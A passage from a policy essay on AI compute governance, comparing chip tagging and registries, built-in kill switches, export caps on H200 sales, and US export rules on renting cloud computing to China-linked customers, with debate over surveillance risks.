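Governments cannot enforce a legal cap on training unless they know who has enough chips to break it. Scher and Thiergart describe a process of finding the chips, excluding sites that are too small for a large run, and then checking the remaining sites. Distributed training makes it harder to exclude small sites, because a developer might combine several with about 5,000 chips each.

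It can be unclear who "has" a chip. BIS recognised in its guidance on the January 2025 country allocations that different companies may own the data centre, own the chips, guard the building, secure the network and use the computing power. Chips sold under an ordinary licence counted against the host country's allocation, while approved companies could have their own allocations, so calculating a country's total required knowing who each buyer was.

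A cap on sales needs less tracking. In January 2026, the United States reopened a path for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for domestic use. An exporter can calculate the limit from its own sales records, but those records leave out smuggled chips. The rule also requires the Chinese buyer to screen remote users, which Tang and Tran think will be hard to verify inside China.

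Licensing chips one by one already involves a form of tagging, because each licence is for a specific chip and the authority has to decide whether its owner qualifies. Vitalik Buterin's weekly signatures are an exception because they would be the same for every chip.

Tagging needs a penalty from outside the chip, such as prosecution or a refusal to sell the owner more chips. A switch could supply the penalty itself, but people would still have to notice the violation and decide to withhold the licence. CSIS asks whether controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions, and this reliance on people suggests that for most purposes they probably can't.

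### When are they really alternatives?

Caps and switches can replace tagging in a few situations. If every new chip had a reliable limit on its outside links, governments would have less reason to track buyers, because buyers could not combine their chips to train a large model. A production quota limits the total number of new chips, so governments don't need to track each one to enforce it. Buterin's signature scheme could pause most AI computing worldwide without a registry.

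More often, the tools work together. In the diversion case, tagging locates the missing chips and a switch disables them. In the training case, the law sets the limit and inspectors use a registry to know where to look. Where courts and inspectors can reach the owner, tagging and ordinary law may make a switch unnecessary. The case for a switch is strongest when owners are outside the law's reach, or when rival states each want assurance that the other has stopped.

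### Limits on rented computing

A government can get some of the benefits of a switch without putting anything in the chip if companies rent out access to chips instead of selling them abroad. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compares the two approaches. After a sale, the exporting government has little control over who gets the chips next and none over their use. A cloud company keeps control for as long as the customer rents.

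For years, American export law largely did not cover rented computing. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley (2026), *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not have detected this, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

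A new rule narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance, the unit used for the earlier country allocations. That equals about 758 H100s, which would need more than ten years to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the speed in the earlier examples.

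The rule counts linked data centres together. It also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government is therefore enforcing a limit on computing by threatening to restrict future chip sales, without locking the chips that data centres already have.

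Customers may still split their work among many small, unconnected rentals. Tang and Tran report the views of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Several members warned that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. Cloud companies would then need more information about lawful customers, and might have to compare payments and patterns of use to find linked accounts. Other members thought a threshold could still exempt ordinary research, which uses far less computing than frontier training.

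### Renting instead of selling, and refusing future sales

Governments could go further and keep most chips in a few trusted countries. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead. The chips would stay in a few large data centres, which are easier to track. In an emergency, the operators could cut off access within minutes.

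Foreign customers would lose some independence, because the host government could order the operator to cut them off. Tang and Tran note that owning chips can be cheaper than renting and protects companies better from policy changes. If rented access were too restricted, some customers might try to buy or smuggle chips instead. Heim and Egan advised against a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers partly because it could push those customers towards companies in less regulated countries.

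Refusing future sales works best on companies that expect to keep buying. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sales list at some point after the request for records. A blacklisted company can keep using its old chips, but at the current rate of improvement, in about two years they will have only half the performance of the newest chips. Withholding software updates and technical support would add to the pressure, though a chip can keep running on the software it already has. Neither penalty matters much to a smuggler who has already delivered all the chips a customer wanted.

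### Is tagging a first step towards a switch?

*The Closing Window* supports tagging because it keeps stronger options open. It warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if chips become too hard to track, so it recommends that they start looking for existing stockpiles now. IAPS also wrote that location checks "could unlock new governance mechanisms", and Belfield's staged plan begins with a registry.

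Tagging is worth starting early because a registry that began a year late and covered only new sales would miss every chip added over the next 12 months. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, those chips will provide about 1.6 times as much computing power as all the chips in use today. Early tagging would also let a government adopt a cap or switch later without committing it to either.

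Critics have reason to fear the same progression. A manufacturer could turn location checks into a basic switch by updating the firmware so that a chip stops working if it fails a check. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments could require new chips to prove their location "in order to function", so the tag in this proposal already includes a switch.

The registry could also expand to record what owners do with their chips, not just who owns them. Al Ramiah and colleagues want it to include each chip's declared purpose. Software would flag a chip that appeared in the wrong region or ran for more hours than its declared project required.

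Weak results from tagging could encourage this expansion. Hoefer points out in Tech Policy Press that location data cannot show whether a chip in Singapore is being used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. Officials would probably ask next for information about users and their work.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund responds to fears of surveillance by saying that, under the Chip Security Act, location data would go to companies, which would notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Officials would have no live feed. But Nvidia's own programme already involves officials more directly. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool will verify the chips' identity and location for BIS audits.

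Tagging makes a switch easier to build, but politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering, since Foster's expiring licences never became a requirement in the Chip Security Act. Lawmakers who want tagging without a switch could prohibit officials from requiring a switch without a new vote in Congress, and limit what a registry may record. Anyone who expects a sudden AI emergency would see the voting requirement as a serious drawback, because Congress might not be able to vote, and manufacturers could not update the chips, before the damage was done.
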